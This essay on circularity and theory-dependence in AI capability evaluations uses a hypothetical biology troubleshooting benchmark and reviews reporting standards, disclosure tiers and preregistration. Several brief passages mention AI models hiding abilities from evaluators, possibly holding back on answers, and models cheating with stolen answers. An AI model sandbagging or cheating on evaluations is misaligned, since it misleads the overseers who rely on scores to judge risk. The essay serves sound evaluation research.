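Every step from the 62 matches to a claim about skill or danger took some theory, and someone who distrusts AI evaluation could object that the evidence is therefore circular. Suppose one group of evaluators thinks that troubleshooting consists of knowing which faults have which causes. They write 100 questions about causes, and the AI model matches the key on 62, so they conclude that it has a fair amount of troubleshooting skill. If it had matched on 20, they would have concluded that it has little. Neither result could have shown them that troubleshooting is something else. Another group thinks the skill lies in choosing what to check first, so it writes a different test, whose results could not prove that group wrong either. More testing will then never bring the two groups to agree, because each will interpret its results by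 its own theory.

Peter Kosso describes the general worry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Observation* (1998): if a theory determines both which evidence is used and what it means, testing seems circular and self-serving. But he notes that if testing were circular in this way, theory-laden observations would always favour the theory, and the history of science has plenty of cases where they counted against it.

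The objection is right about a single score. The first group's theory is compatible with any number of matches from 0 to 100, so a score of 62 can't support it. But the theory also implies things that could turn out false, for example that AI models with high scores will be better at diagnosing faults when they aren't given options to choose from.

Doboszewski and Elder (2025), in *How Theory-laden are Observations of Black Holes?*, regard dependence on theory as a normal feature of measurement. They think it causes trouble when the assumptions rule out a contrary result, or make one very unlikely, even if the assumptions are false. They think it also causes trouble when nobody can independently check the step that relies on them. Whether an assumption is circular also depends on the question. Assuming that troubleshooting is a single skill is circular if we are testing whether it is one,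 but mostly harmless if we are testing whether this month's AI model beats last month's on the same questions.

### Checking one instrument against another

In 1989 Allan Franklin and his co-authors discussed an experiment that tests whether objects expand when heated, using a mercury thermometer to measure temperature. This looks viciously circular, because the thermometer works only if mercury expands. Their solution, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was to calibrate the thermometer against a constant-volume gas thermometer, which relies on the pressure of a gas instead of the expansion of a liquid.

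The second instrument has to work differently from the first, and the comparison has to cover the right range. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on a book by the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang, gives readings from thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water. All three read 0 at one end of the scale and 100 at the other because their makers marked them that way. But when the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26. Similarly, two troubleshooting tests will probably both give a tiny AI model a very low score and the best model a high one, so the informative comparison is between the models in the middle.

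Checking one AI benchmark against another is usually like checking one mercury thermometer against another, because both can share the same error. Most benchmarks use written questions and answers, the people who write them read the same textbooks, and the models being tested trained on much of the same text. If familiarity with textbook prose raises a model's score on one benchmark, it will probably raise its score on others. Uplift trials work on a different principle, since they record what people manage to do with a model's help, but they are slow and expensive.

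Some hypotheses also give us reason to doubt the instruments used to test them. Roush, in *Testability and Candor*, asks whether the theory under test is relevant to the reliability of the test procedure. The theory that mercury expands doesn't imply that gas thermometers are unreliable. But the theory that an AI model hides its abilities from evaluators does imply that its low scores are unreliable, perhaps on every test it recognizes as a test. Agreement between several such tests would then be weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

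### Assumptions that leave the result open

Kosso suggests that the theories supporting an observation should be independent of the theory it tests. The marks on our test largely meet this condition, because the answer key relies on cell biology. The total score is less independent, because the evaluators chose the questions based on their theory of troubleshooting.

But Kosso's condition may be stricter than necessary. In the 1880s Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the earth's motion through the ether by comparing light that travelled along two perpendicular arms of an apparatus. They found no effect. Some physicists then proposed that motion through the ether shortens the apparatus by just enough to hide the effect. Morley and Dayton Miller set out to test this proposal, but their calculations assumed that the arms didn't shorten. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia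 of Philosophy, the philosopher Ronald Laymon has shown that this assumption did no harm, because the opposite assumption would have given practically the same predicted result.

Robert Millikan assumed in his oil-drop experiment that all electrons have the same charge. This assumption influenced the design of the experiment, but the philosopher James Woodward points out that the measurements could still have shown that there was no single stable value.

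AI evaluators also need to allow for a contrary result, and they can easily rule one out by accident. Suppose they began with 200 questions and kept the 100 on which success correlated most strongly with success on the rest. Those 100 will seem to measure a single skill, but they might seem to even if troubleshooting were three separate skills, as long as most of the original questions tested one of them. To find out whether troubleshooting is a single skill, the evaluators would have to analyse all 200 questions, or write new ones and keep every one that is free of errors.

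### Concepts and instruments that correct each other

A gas thermometer also relies on a theory, so calibration moves the problem back a step. Early physicists couldn't use the laws of heat to decide which thermometer was right, because they needed a thermometer to test those laws. Chang argues that they solved this problem gradually. Once they trusted thermometers over touch, each better instrument allowed more precise tests of theories, which helped people build better instruments. Physicists never had a measurement free of assumptions. They worked out what temperature is while working out how to measure it, and each round made their theories and instruments more consistent with one another.

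To improve their thermometers, physicists needed something that stayed the same. Pure water at a given pressure always boiled at the same temperature, so when two thermometers gave different readings for it, physicists knew the difference came from the thermometers. AI evaluators lack a similar fixed reference. Developers replace their models every few months, and test questions leak into training data, so a revised test usually goes to a new set of models. If the scores rise, the test may have become easier or the models better. Keeping a few models unchanged and giving them every version of the test would help. But newer models might arrive at their answers differently, so a revision that measures the old models better might not measure the new ones well.

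Thomas Kuhn thought that scientists more often use theory to correct measurements than the reverse. John Dalton's law that elements combine in whole-number proportions at first conflicted with some of the best measurements available. Chemists improved their techniques by assuming the law, which worked because the law was right and was precise enough to show which measurements were off. No theory of reasoning or troubleshooting predicts AI scores that precisely. An evaluator who keeps adjusting a test until it agrees with such a theory could easily be fitting the test to a mistaken theory.

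### When a prediction fails

Suppose the evaluators predict that AI models with high scores on the 100 questions will be better at finding faults planted in real experiments, but these models turn out to be no better. The theory of troubleshooting may be wrong, the faults may have been badly chosen, or the technicians may have described them poorly to the models. Pierre Duhem wrote that a physicist in this position learns only that "at least one of the hypotheses constituting this group is unacceptable". W. V. Quine extended the point beyond physics, and philosophers now call it the Duhem–Quine problem.

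A small calculation shows how dependence on theory can keep people from agreeing. Suppose two evaluators differ in how much they trust the theory and the laboratory test, and whether one is sound is independent of whether the other is. The prediction is certain to come true if both are sound, and has a 50% chance otherwise.

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the theory is right, before the result | 60% | 90% |
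| Chance that the laboratory test is sound, before the result | 90% | 60% |
| Chance that the theory is right, after the prediction fails | 13% | 78% |
| Chance that the laboratory test is sound, after the prediction fails | 78% | 13% |

A and B both updated correctly on the same result, but A now rejects the theory and B rejects the test. We would expect this kind of stalemate if the circularity objection were right.

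But they could have checked the laboratory test first, for instance by giving it to experienced technicians and beginners. Suppose the technicians do far better, and both evaluators now put the chance that the test is sound at 95%. If the prediction about AI models then fails, A's confidence in the theory falls to 7% and B's to 31%. They still differ, but both think the theory is probably wrong. This assumes the test works for AI models as it does for people, which B might dispute. That disagreement would be much narrower than the original one, and they could investigate it separately.

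Duhem thought that physicists settle such cases by "good sense". Ritson and Staley (2020), in *How uncertainty can save measurement from circularity and holism*, find this too vague and describe a more systematic practice from particle physics. This practice is one of several ways to find out how much a result depends on a particular assumption.

### Five checks on the 62 matches

Research on black holes faces a severe form of the circularity problem. When two black holes collide, the LIGO and Virgo detectors register gravitational waves. Physicists work out the black holes' masses by comparing the signal with simulations that assume general relativity, but they also want to use the same observations to test general relativity. Doboszewski and Elder identify five strategies that scientists use to reduce the risk of circularity, and each suggests a check on our troubleshooting score.

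The most obvious way to address the circularity is to look for independent evidence. The Event Horizon Telescope produced an image of the object at the centre of the galaxy M87, and astronomers can compare the mass they infer from it with estimates from the motion of nearby stars and gas. For the troubleshooting test, evaluators could ask the AI model to help a technician with 20 experiments that contain planted faults, without offering any options. Finding 12 of the faults would be close to the model's 62% score on the original test, but the theory doesn't imply that the two rates should be equal. A similar ranking of ten AI models on both tests would be more convincing.

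Ritson and Staley describe weakening, the practice of varying the assumptions and widening the reported uncertainty to cover the range of results. The ATLAS group at the Large Hadron Collider measured the ratio of positively to negatively charged W bosons, which are short-lived particles, and got 1.295, with a statistical uncertainty of 0.003 and a systematic uncertainty of 0.010. The analysis required an assumption about how a proton's momentum is divided among the particles inside it, and physicists use the result to test such assumptions. But changing the assumption altered the relevant correction factors by only about 0.1%, while their total uncertainty was between 1% and 2%. The result can support even the assumption used to obtain it, because other plausible assumptions would have led to nearly the same number.

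The troubleshooting score does less well. The AI model could have had the knowledge to answer as few as 49 questions if it guessed blindly, or as many as 68 if the answer key has six errors. A reasonable report would therefore give at least that range, and a wider one if several assumptions are wrong at once. That range is still narrow enough to distinguish a theory that predicts 30 from one that predicts 60, but not theories that predict 55 and 65.

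Evaluators can also compare the result with an explicit alternative. The Event Horizon Telescope team calculated what its data should look like if the object were a wormhole or some other exotic object instead of an ordinary black hole. For troubleshooting skill, the natural alternative is textbook recall. To test it, evaluators could write 50 new questions about faults that appear only in a laboratory's unpublished notebooks. An AI model that relies entirely on recall would have to guess and should get about 12 or 13 right, while one with a skill that carries over should get about 31. A result of 29 would be strong evidence against pure recall, but a result of 14 might just mean that the new questions are harder, so the evaluators should also give them to technicians.

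The explicit comparison only covers rivals that somebody has thought of, while a search for generic effects covers a whole class of them. For example, if the supposed black holes in a collision were really objects with a surface, whatever they were made of, the surface might reflect gravitational waves. Physicists have looked for these echoes and haven't found any so far. On our test, many rival theories imply that the AI model doesn't use the facts of the case. It might be choosing the longest option, or the one that sounds most like a textbook. The evaluators could delete the details that identify the fault and leave the options as they were. If the model relies on those details, its score should fall to about 25. If the score stays at 45, the model is getting many of its matches some other way, even if nobody knows how.

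The last strategy is to add a parameter that would be zero if the original theory were right. Physicists have done this with the equations for gravitational waves, so that the data can favour a departure from general relativity that nobody has worked out in full. For the troubleshooting test, we could write

*P*(match) = σ(*θ* − *b* + *δt*)

This is the item response formula for skill *θ* and difficulty *b*, with every *a* set to 1 and one term added. In that term, *t* is 1 if the fault appears in standard textbooks and 0 if it doesn't. If *δ* is well above zero, textbook coverage of the fault helps the model by more than the question's difficulty can explain.

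Suppose half of the 100 questions are about textbook faults, and the model matches the key on 40 of those and 22 of the others. The gap is 36 percentage points, give or take about 18. But textbook faults could be easier, and one model's marks aren't enough to separate *δ* from *b*. If technicians find the two halves equally hard, a difference in difficulty becomes a much less plausible explanation. The extra terms that Jo and Wilson propose for phrasing and context have a similar limitation. They require the assumption that the effects of natural rewordings average out to zero. Otherwise, the terms could absorb some of the ability they were meant to isolate.

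Physicists can't use two of the strategies for a single collision between black holes. They get one signal and have no other access to the objects, and if they weakened their assumptions enough to stop depending on general relativity, they would learn very little. Doboszewski and Elder are still optimistic because the other three strategies apply. AI evaluators are better off in this respect, since they can usually run the same model again under different conditions.

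### Do benchmarks agree where they should?

A construct theory also predicts which tests should agree. Tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity) and correlate less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). As Bean and colleagues put it, results should correlate "with, and only with, tests for similar phenomena". If every benchmark correlates equally with every other, it is hard to justify calling one a test of mathematics and another a test of reading.

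*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) examined this using the scores of 4,395 AI models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The scores came from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models that stopped accepting entries in March 2025. The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64. Two tasks that both involve looking up the attributes of items in a list correlated at 0.93, while a task about sports and a logic puzzle about who is lying correlated at only 0.11. Similar tasks can therefore correlate more strongly than dissimilar ones, as they should, but most tasks correlated fairly well with most others.

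One reason scores on different subtasks correlate is the size of the models. The number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, explained between 12% and 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the subtask. For two subtasks near the top of that range, size alone would produce a correlation of about 0.5. When Kearns controlled for size, the average correlation fell to 0.48. The remaining correlation may reflect shared abilities or the amount and quality of training data, which he didn't control for.

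He then used factor analysis, a method that explains the correlations among many scores by a few underlying quantities, or factors. Earlier studies of AI models had tended to find a dominant factor, and Kearns suspected that it mostly reflected the models' size. He tried different assumptions about how the factors produce scores, using five factors each time. The table shows how much of the variation shared by the subtasks the three largest factors accounted for.

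| Relation between factors and scores | Size in the model? | Largest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | No | 72% | 16% | not given |
| S-shaped curve | No | 41% | 37% | 14% |
| S-shaped curve | Yes | 41% | 36% | 14% |

The dominant factor is already gone in the second-to-last row, where the version includes the curve but leaves out size. Kearns attributes its removal to separating size from capability in the last row, but the three largest factors in that version still rise with size. The apparent number of major abilities therefore depended mainly on the assumed shape of the curve, which has little to do with what anyone thinks reasoning is.

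These results are also limited because all the models are old and many are variants of the same few originals. All 19 tasks come from one benchmark of especially hard tasks, so high correlations among them don't show that AI models lack distinct abilities more generally.

An earlier study that Kearns describes bears more directly on the circularity objection. Ilić and Gignac (2024) used the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities to assign benchmark tasks to abilities such as reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but the scores of 591 AI models did not fit that structure. The version that did fit had a general factor behind every test, which accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores, and one narrower factor that mixed reading and writing with specialist knowledge. The researchers had chosen and grouped the tests according to the theory, and the results still went against it.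 Someone who wants to keep the theory can fairly use Duhem's point to reply that the researchers assigned the tasks to the wrong abilities. But then they have to propose a better assignment, which other researchers can also test.

### Predicting outcomes instead

One might try to avoid the circularity by judging tests only on how well they predict outcomes. If a troubleshooting score predicts how many cell cultures a laboratory will save, what the score measures may not matter.

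Ruan and colleagues (2024), whose work Kearns also describes, reduced the scores of 77 AI models on seven benchmarks to three numbers per model, which captured almost 97% of the variation. Without needing to establish that these numbers correspond to real abilities, they used results from weaker models alone to predict how stronger ones would do on other tasks, including some where progress had seemed sudden. Their predictions were better than those based on the models' size or the computing power used to train them.

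Kearns compared this method with his own, which allows for measurement error in each benchmark. For each of the 19 subtasks, he fitted both methods to the lowest 80% of scores and predicted the highest 20%. The average squared error was 3.56 for predictions from size alone, 1.47 for Ruan and colleagues' method and 1.16 for his own. Both methods clearly predicted better than size alone. The difference between the two, which Kearns presents as an improvement, is not statistically significant (*P* = 0.64), and about 70% of it comes from a single subtask. So far, a more careful theory of measurement has not been shown to predict better, which is a point in favour of people who care only about prediction.

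Still, they have to decide what to predict. For a laboratory, the outcome could be the number of cultures saved, the time technicians spend, or whether technicians learn to find the next fault themselves. An AI model that recommends throwing away every doubtful culture might save time but teach technicians nothing. Anyone who chooses among these outcomes is deciding what good troubleshooting is, which the construct theory was supposed to define.

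Trends from past models may also fail for new ones. In Kearns's contest, both methods made larger errors on the highest scores, which matter most for forecasting, than on the scores he fitted them to. Suppose that among past AI models, every ten extra points on our test went with three more cultures saved per 100. A new model scores 92, which is 30 points more than ours, so the trend predicts nine more cultures saved per 100. But its developer trained it on thousands of practice questions in the same format. If scores and saved cultures used to rise together because both depended on understanding experiments, the trend may no longer hold after the extra practice. It may still hold if both depended on knowing a lot of facts and the practice questions taught the model many more. The old data fit both explanations, so we need a theory of what the score measures to choose between the forecasts.

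Evaluators could avoid this by recording the outcome again for every new model, but then they would hardly need the test score, which they use mainly to predict the outcome. They can't do this for severe harms, because they would have to let the harm happen. Instead, they have to study a harmless substitute, such as growing an ordinary cell culture, and they need a threat model to judge what success at the substitute implies about the harmful task.

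## How evaluation reports can declare what a score assumes

Evaluators who need a theory to interpret a score can state that theory in their report, so that readers who reject it can work out which conclusions still hold. Educational testers have long expected this. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish jointly, call on test developers to describe the construct, set out each intended interpretation and use of the scores, and provide evidence for it. Developers should also warn users about likely interpretations that nobody has checked. Under the *Standards*, the developers of the troubleshooting test would have to state whether they offer 62 as a measure of skill or only as a count. But the associations wrote the *Standards* for tests of people, so the document doesn't cover refusals, computing budgets or threat models.

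Several groups have since written guidance for AI tests, but none of it fully covers all four claims someone might make from the 62 matches.

### What existing guidance asks for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reporting benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria, and a report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each. Many concern how the score was produced, such as the number of questions, who wrote the answer key and which version of the model took the test. Others concern danger, and require the developer to describe the actor and the kind of misuse, state which score ranges would rule the capability in or out, and disclose whether it chose those ranges before or after running the test. The report should also name evidence that would have falsified its conclusions.

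In one of their sample passages, for a test much like ours, the evaluators register in advance that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice troubleshooting test would be strong evidence against expert-level skill, because novices with undergraduate science training score 60%. A higher score would be only minor evidence for the skill and would call for more testing. Our model's 62% is just above that threshold, close enough for chance to matter a lot. A model that would get 65% of all such questions right would still score below 60% on about one test in eight.

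McCaslin and colleagues want developers to explain briefly why a test is a suitable measure of the capability, but they don't ask for a rival explanation of the score, so a report could probably satisfy every criterion without mentioning textbook recall. They also say that the standard covers only the quality of reporting. A badly designed test can do well on it if the developer describes the test fully.

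The Evaluation Card that Jo and Wilson propose has nearly the opposite strengths. On it, evaluators state what a higher score should mean, whether the tasks draw on separate skills, which sources of variation they average over or hold fixed, and whether their conclusions hold under other plausible theories. In their experiment, for example, Jo and Wilson averaged over different wordings of each question but kept the models' settings and the surrounding context fixed. The card has no entry for who might misuse a model or what would count as too dangerous.

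NIST published a draft of AI 800-2, its guide to automated benchmarks, in January 2026 and took comments until March 31. It appears not to have published a final version, and international guidance from July still cites the draft. The last part of the draft covers analysing and reporting results. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft recommends that evaluators quantify uncertainty, consider publishing results for individual questions, and qualify their claims. Its companion, AI 800-3, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions.

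The Princeton researchers want stronger qualifications than the draft contains. They tested 14 models in over 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. A laboratory manager could work around a model that always fails on the same faults, but not one whose failures change from run to run. The researchers also want reports to state whether a person will check the model's work, since 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant but too low for a system that acts alone.

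The most detailed official advice on the claim about skill comes from *Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). It tells evaluators to define the construct precisely and in advance, list what the definition leaves out, and measure the construct's components separately. It also warns that automatic marking can push evaluators towards constructs that are easy for a machine to score. A team might set out to test how a model chooses its first check and end up testing whether it picks the right multiple-choice letter.

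NAAIMES also covers details that can change a count unnoticed. The company that runs a model may use a compressed copy with weaker abilities, so the report should name the provider. The rule for combining repeated attempts matters even more. Under a common rule called pass@*k*, a question counts as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds. With five attempts, our model would score 99% if it had an independent 62% chance on every attempt, but only 62% if it always repeated its answers.

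Good elicitation can make a score less precise because it uses up questions. NAAIMES advises evaluators to tune their prompts on different questions from those they report, and suggests keeping 20–30% of the questions for the final run as a starting point. With 100 questions, that might leave 25, and the margin of error would grow from under ten points to 19. NAAIMES notes that the absolute number of questions usually matters more than the percentage. Its guidance doesn't cover uplift studies or tests of propensity, so it doesn't apply to the claim about harm.

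Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a government department, wrote a shorter guide for the same network. The guide, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, adds the context of use that a test represents and any conflicts of interest. Context matters because a score from one attempt per question may represent ordinary use, but someone trying to get around a model's safeguards might ask the same thing in hundreds of ways.

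Developers of general-purpose models can sign a European Union code of practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. NAAIMES notes that an appendix to the code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, the result shouldn't be an artefact of the test, it should hold outside the test, and others should be able to reproduce it. NAAIMES treats construct validity separately, so a developer might make a good case on all three points and still leave "troubleshooting skill" undefined.

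The table gives a rough comparison.

| Guidance | Count | Similar questions | Skill | Harm | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educational testing *Standards* | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Anything specific to AI |
| STREAM | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Rival explanations of the score |
| Evaluation Card | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Threat model |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Little | Link from capability to harm |
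| NAAIMES | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Interpretation and uplift |
| ISED | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Results that would change the conclusion |
| EU code, evaluation appendix | Yes | Partly | Not by name | Partly | Definition of the skill |

The US government's guidance on the claim about harm is at an even earlier stage. On November 24, 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a first draft, with a deadline of February 22. ("SI" is short for superintelligence.)

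### What three developers reported in 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, which all three researchers had helped write. For most benchmarks, two of the researchers judged each criterion separately, and all three then settled any disagreements. They also sent their judgments to the companies for comment. The companies published these reports before STREAM existed, so the comparison describes their reporting habits rather than compliance with a standard they had accepted.

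Of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues counted, 16 were partly met by at least one report, and eight were fully met by at least one. The reports met far fewer criteria for any single benchmark. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. The best result for any benchmark was 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

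No report met the other seven criteria. None gave an example question from a benchmark, a full account of elicitation, or specific conditions that would have falsified its conclusions about capability. These omissions matter especially for the later claims, because a reader could see how many answers a model got right but couldn't tell what sort of thinking the questions required or what result would have changed the company's verdict. Anthropic, for instance, described a private set of 33 questions on "biological weapons", which might have required anything from recalling facts to planning.

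A report can state how a test was scored and still mislead readers who don't know the alternative. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggests no progress. It disclosed that it had used a version in which the model picks a single correct option. The test's creators later recommended a harder version, in which the model has to find every correct statement. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have been too close to its ceiling to separate the two models. The question sets also differed slightly, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

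The Gemini report gave confidence intervals for the same test but no human scores. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores to Google's chart of six tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three and plausibly matched them on the other three. The added scores make the results much easier to interpret, and more worrying. But the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did, so the comparison on that test favors Gemini.

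All of this is over a year old, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were already becoming more detailed. Some 2026 documents do include more detail. For example, Reflection AI's report on its Beam model includes an expert score for the virology test, and Anthropic's August risk report divides its case on misalignment into claims that outsiders can dispute separately. Two documents are too few to establish what is now normal.

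### A declaration for the 62 matches

Suppose the evaluators of the troubleshooting test want to state everything a reader needs to judge their conclusions. With invented details, their declaration might read:

> We gave the model 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each and counted one answer per question. Ten attempts ended in server crashes, and we reran those questions, as our written rules required. The model's answers matched the key on 62 questions. Counting the crashes as failures would give 62 out of 110, or 56%. Our program accepts only the letter of an option, and accepting the wording too would raise the count to 68. A second biologist disagrees with the key on six questions, and her answers would give a count of 59. Each question describes a fault drawn at random from a list of 2,000. We estimate that the model would be right 62% of the time, with a 95% interval from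 52% to 71%, if our writers turned the whole list into questions and we kept the same prompt and settings. The interval does not allow for other writers, questions without options, or later versions of the model. We define troubleshooting skill as the ability to work out, from a description of a failed experiment, which cause best explains the failure. This excludes noticing a fault without a prompt, choosing what to check first, and handling equipment. We think the questions draw mainly on this skill. The most serious rival theory is that the model recalls faults from textbooks. It matched the key on 40 of the 50 faults that standard textbooks describe and on 22 of the other 50, although technicians found the two halves equally hard. Recall of those textbooks plus guessing would produce only 12 or 13 matches in the second half, so we doubt that recall explains the whole score, though it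 probably explains part of it. We tuned the prompt on 40 other questions and let the model write up to 30,000 words of working for each answer, without internet access. We tested the release of November 2 through the developer's own service, with its biology filters off. Of the 38 answers that did not match, six named the keyed cause in words, three were refusals and 29 chose another option. We did not train the model on practice questions. Better elicitation might raise the score, and we cannot rule out that the model held back on some of the 29. We use the score to assess one threat model, in which a former laboratory technician, working alone, wants to produce a dangerous pathogen but lacks the knowledge to find out why an experiment has failed. The score is little help in assessing a beginner who lacks manual skill. Before the test, we registered three responses with an outside evaluator.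 Below 40%, we would treat the score as strong evidence that the model cannot give this technician useful advice. From 40% to 75%, we would run an uplift study with experienced technicians. Above 75%, we would recommend added safeguards without waiting for a study. We will therefore run the study, and we make no claim yet about uplift. If the rival theory is right, we should stop saying that the model has troubleshooting skill, and 44% is a better forecast than 62% for faults outside the textbooks. We would still run the study but expect less uplift, because the technician could look up textbook faults herself. We will withdraw the claim about skill if the model gets fewer than 19 of 50 new questions right, on faults that appear only in unpublished laboratory notebooks and that technicians find no harder than the old ones, or if it still matches more than 40 answers after we delete the details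 that identify each fault. The developer paid for this test and read this declaration before publication but could not change it.

Much of this follows existing guidance. The scoring rule, elicitation, threat model and registered score ranges correspond to criteria in STREAM. The definition of the skill, with its list of exclusions, follows NAAIMES. The interval and the note about payment follow ISED. Jo and Wilson ask evaluators to check their conclusions under other theories.

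The rest of the declaration is new. None of the guidance asks evaluators to name the most serious rival, state what it predicts, and work out how the decision about safeguards would change if it were true, or to list the explanations for failure that remain open. STREAM asks for falsification conditions, but only for a report's overall conclusions about capability and risk. The declaration adds one for the claim that this test measures this skill. It also gives the counts under scoring rules that the evaluators rejected, which goes a little further than STREAM's request for results under alternative conditions.

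The declaration lets a reader see which conclusions depend on the disputed assumptions. The claim about skill does, because a plausible rival explanation accounts for part of the score. The decision to run an uplift study depends on them much less. The four ways of counting give 56%, 59%, 62% and 68%, all well inside the range that calls for a study, and even the 44% for faults outside textbooks is inside it. A single cut-off at 60%, as in McCaslin and colleagues' sample passage, would have ruled out the capability under only two of the four counts.

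The rule for withdrawing the claim also has drawbacks. A model that only guesses would pass the check, by answering at least 19 of the 50 questions correctly, about 3% of the time. A model with a true rate of 62% would almost never fail. But if the model's true rate on such faults is 44%, as its results on the old questions suggest, it would fail about one time in six, and the evaluators would withdraw a claim that was partly right. They could reduce both kinds of error by writing more questions, if they can find enough unpublished notebooks.

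### Whether a declaration is worth writing

Many engineers use benchmarks without a theory of what they measure, and seem to manage well. For example, a team training a model may run the same test every night and keep whichever version scores higher. In response to this objection, Jo and Wilson accept that such uses are legitimate but argue that the team still makes assumptions about which differences between versions are meaningful and which are noise.

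The reply is correct, though it doesn't justify a page of text for every nightly test. If the team only wants to know whether last night's change broke something, a note of the settings and scoring rule is enough. A fuller declaration is needed when someone quotes the score outside the team. The nightly 62 may then appear in a launch announcement as evidence of scientific skill, or in a safety report as evidence that the model is harmless, though the engineers who produced it may have intended neither use. ISED suggests that disclosure should be proportionate to a system's risk and potential impact, which seems a sensible way to limit the work.

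Declarations might also become boilerplate. A compliance practitioner writes in Corporate Compliance Insights that an organization can become very good at showing that it completed an assessment without showing that it assessed the right risk. This is one person's experience, but the problem is familiar from the risk warnings in financial prospectuses. ISED has a related worry that rigid requirements encourage people to game them.

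McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones. For example, they ask whether a report states that someone independently reviewed the answer key, rather than whether it describes how the developer built the test. They also had five people score two reports using a late draft of the criteria, then clarified the criteria in response to the feedback.

Specific questions help, but a company can still answer them with stock phrases. A declaration is better judged by whether its sentences would be out of place in a report on another benchmark. "Results may not generalize to all settings" would fit in any report, and no result could show it to be false. "We will withdraw the claim if the model gets fewer than 19 of 50 notebook questions right" applies to only one test, and an outsider with 50 suitable questions could hold the evaluators to it. Such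 a sentence is harder to copy because someone has to work out what the theory predicts. It also takes more preparation. The evaluators in our example needed a second biologist, a group of technicians and 40 spare questions before they could write their declaration.

### Keeping details from attackers

Some information that helps readers judge a test could also help someone misuse the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* proposes three tiers of disclosure for biological safety tests. Developers would publish the research question, the general method, the main findings and the study's limitations. They would share more sensitive material with trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers. They would give training data, private test sets and details of a model's particular weaknesses only to those responsible for dealing with the risk.

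The Forum puts the theory behind a score, including fully specified threat models and detailed interpretation of results, in the middle tier. The public would therefore see that a model scored 62% and that the company rates the risk as low, but might not see how the company got from the score to the rating.

An outline is usually enough to close most of this gap. McCaslin and colleagues give a sample threat model for publication, which describes a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, for whom specialized laboratory techniques are a major barrier. This lets a reader judge whether a written troubleshooting test is relevant without giving an attacker a method. The same is true of the description of the former technician in the declaration above. Publishing the test questions, however, could spread hazardous knowledge, and later models might learn the answers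 in training, so ISED recommends holding back part of every test set.

Elicitation is the hardest item to assign to a tier. The Forum reports that many experts would publish the methods, but too few agreed to put them in the public tier. As a compromise, it suggests that developers might publish the number of hours they spent on elicitation. That would help a reader judge how much effort they made, but not whether their approach was good.

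When a developer withholds material, an independent body can inspect it and publish a statement about it, and STREAM gives credit for such statements. METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report shows that this can add information, since seeing the withheld examples lowered the reviewers' opinion of the company's monitoring. But readers have to trust the reviewer and the terms of access, which in that case gave Anthropic a veto. Few organizations have the expertise to do this work.

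Tiered disclosure can also bias the public record. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability, partly because outsiders need to check the claim. If the model has crossed a threshold, the developer may publish little more than the overall risk level. Each policy is reasonable on its own, but together they mean that outside researchers will see detailed evidence mostly from models that performed poorly on dangerous tasks.

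### Choosing the theory after seeing the score

A declaration doesn't show whether the evaluators chose their assumptions before or after seeing the score. Suppose a company has to delay a release if its model scores 60% or more on our test. After seeing a score of 62%, it could decide to count crashed attempts as failures, which lowers the score to 56%, or adopt the second biologist's answers, which lowers it to 59%. Each choice is defensible, and a reader who saw only the final report might find nothing wrong with it. The company could also keep the score and change the theory, by arguing that real troubleshooting consists of choosing the first check, which this test doesn't measure. Its marketing department would have an incentive to describe the same 62 matches as scientific skill.

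Advance registration makes this harder. According to NAAIMES, best practice is for evaluators to document, review and approve their experiments and draft reports of the results before they set up the model for testing. For the troubleshooting test, evaluators would register the scoring rule, the treatment of crashes, the definition of the skill, the rival theory and the responses to different scores. An outside body should hold the document, since a company that keeps its own plans could write several and later present the most convenient one.

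Registration works less well when the evaluators already know roughly what the results will be. A developer usually tests several versions of a model during training, so it may have seen scores of 58 and 61 before it registers a threshold for the final version. Anyone can also look up how earlier models scored on public benchmarks. An independent evaluator who writes new questions and gets access to the model late can more credibly claim to have chosen the theory in advance.

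Evaluators also need room to respond to surprises. Evaluators following a plan that didn't mention stolen answers, for example, would have had to count any success that OpenAI's models gained by cheating in July 2026. In such cases, evaluators should depart from the plan, explain the change, and also report the score under the original rule.

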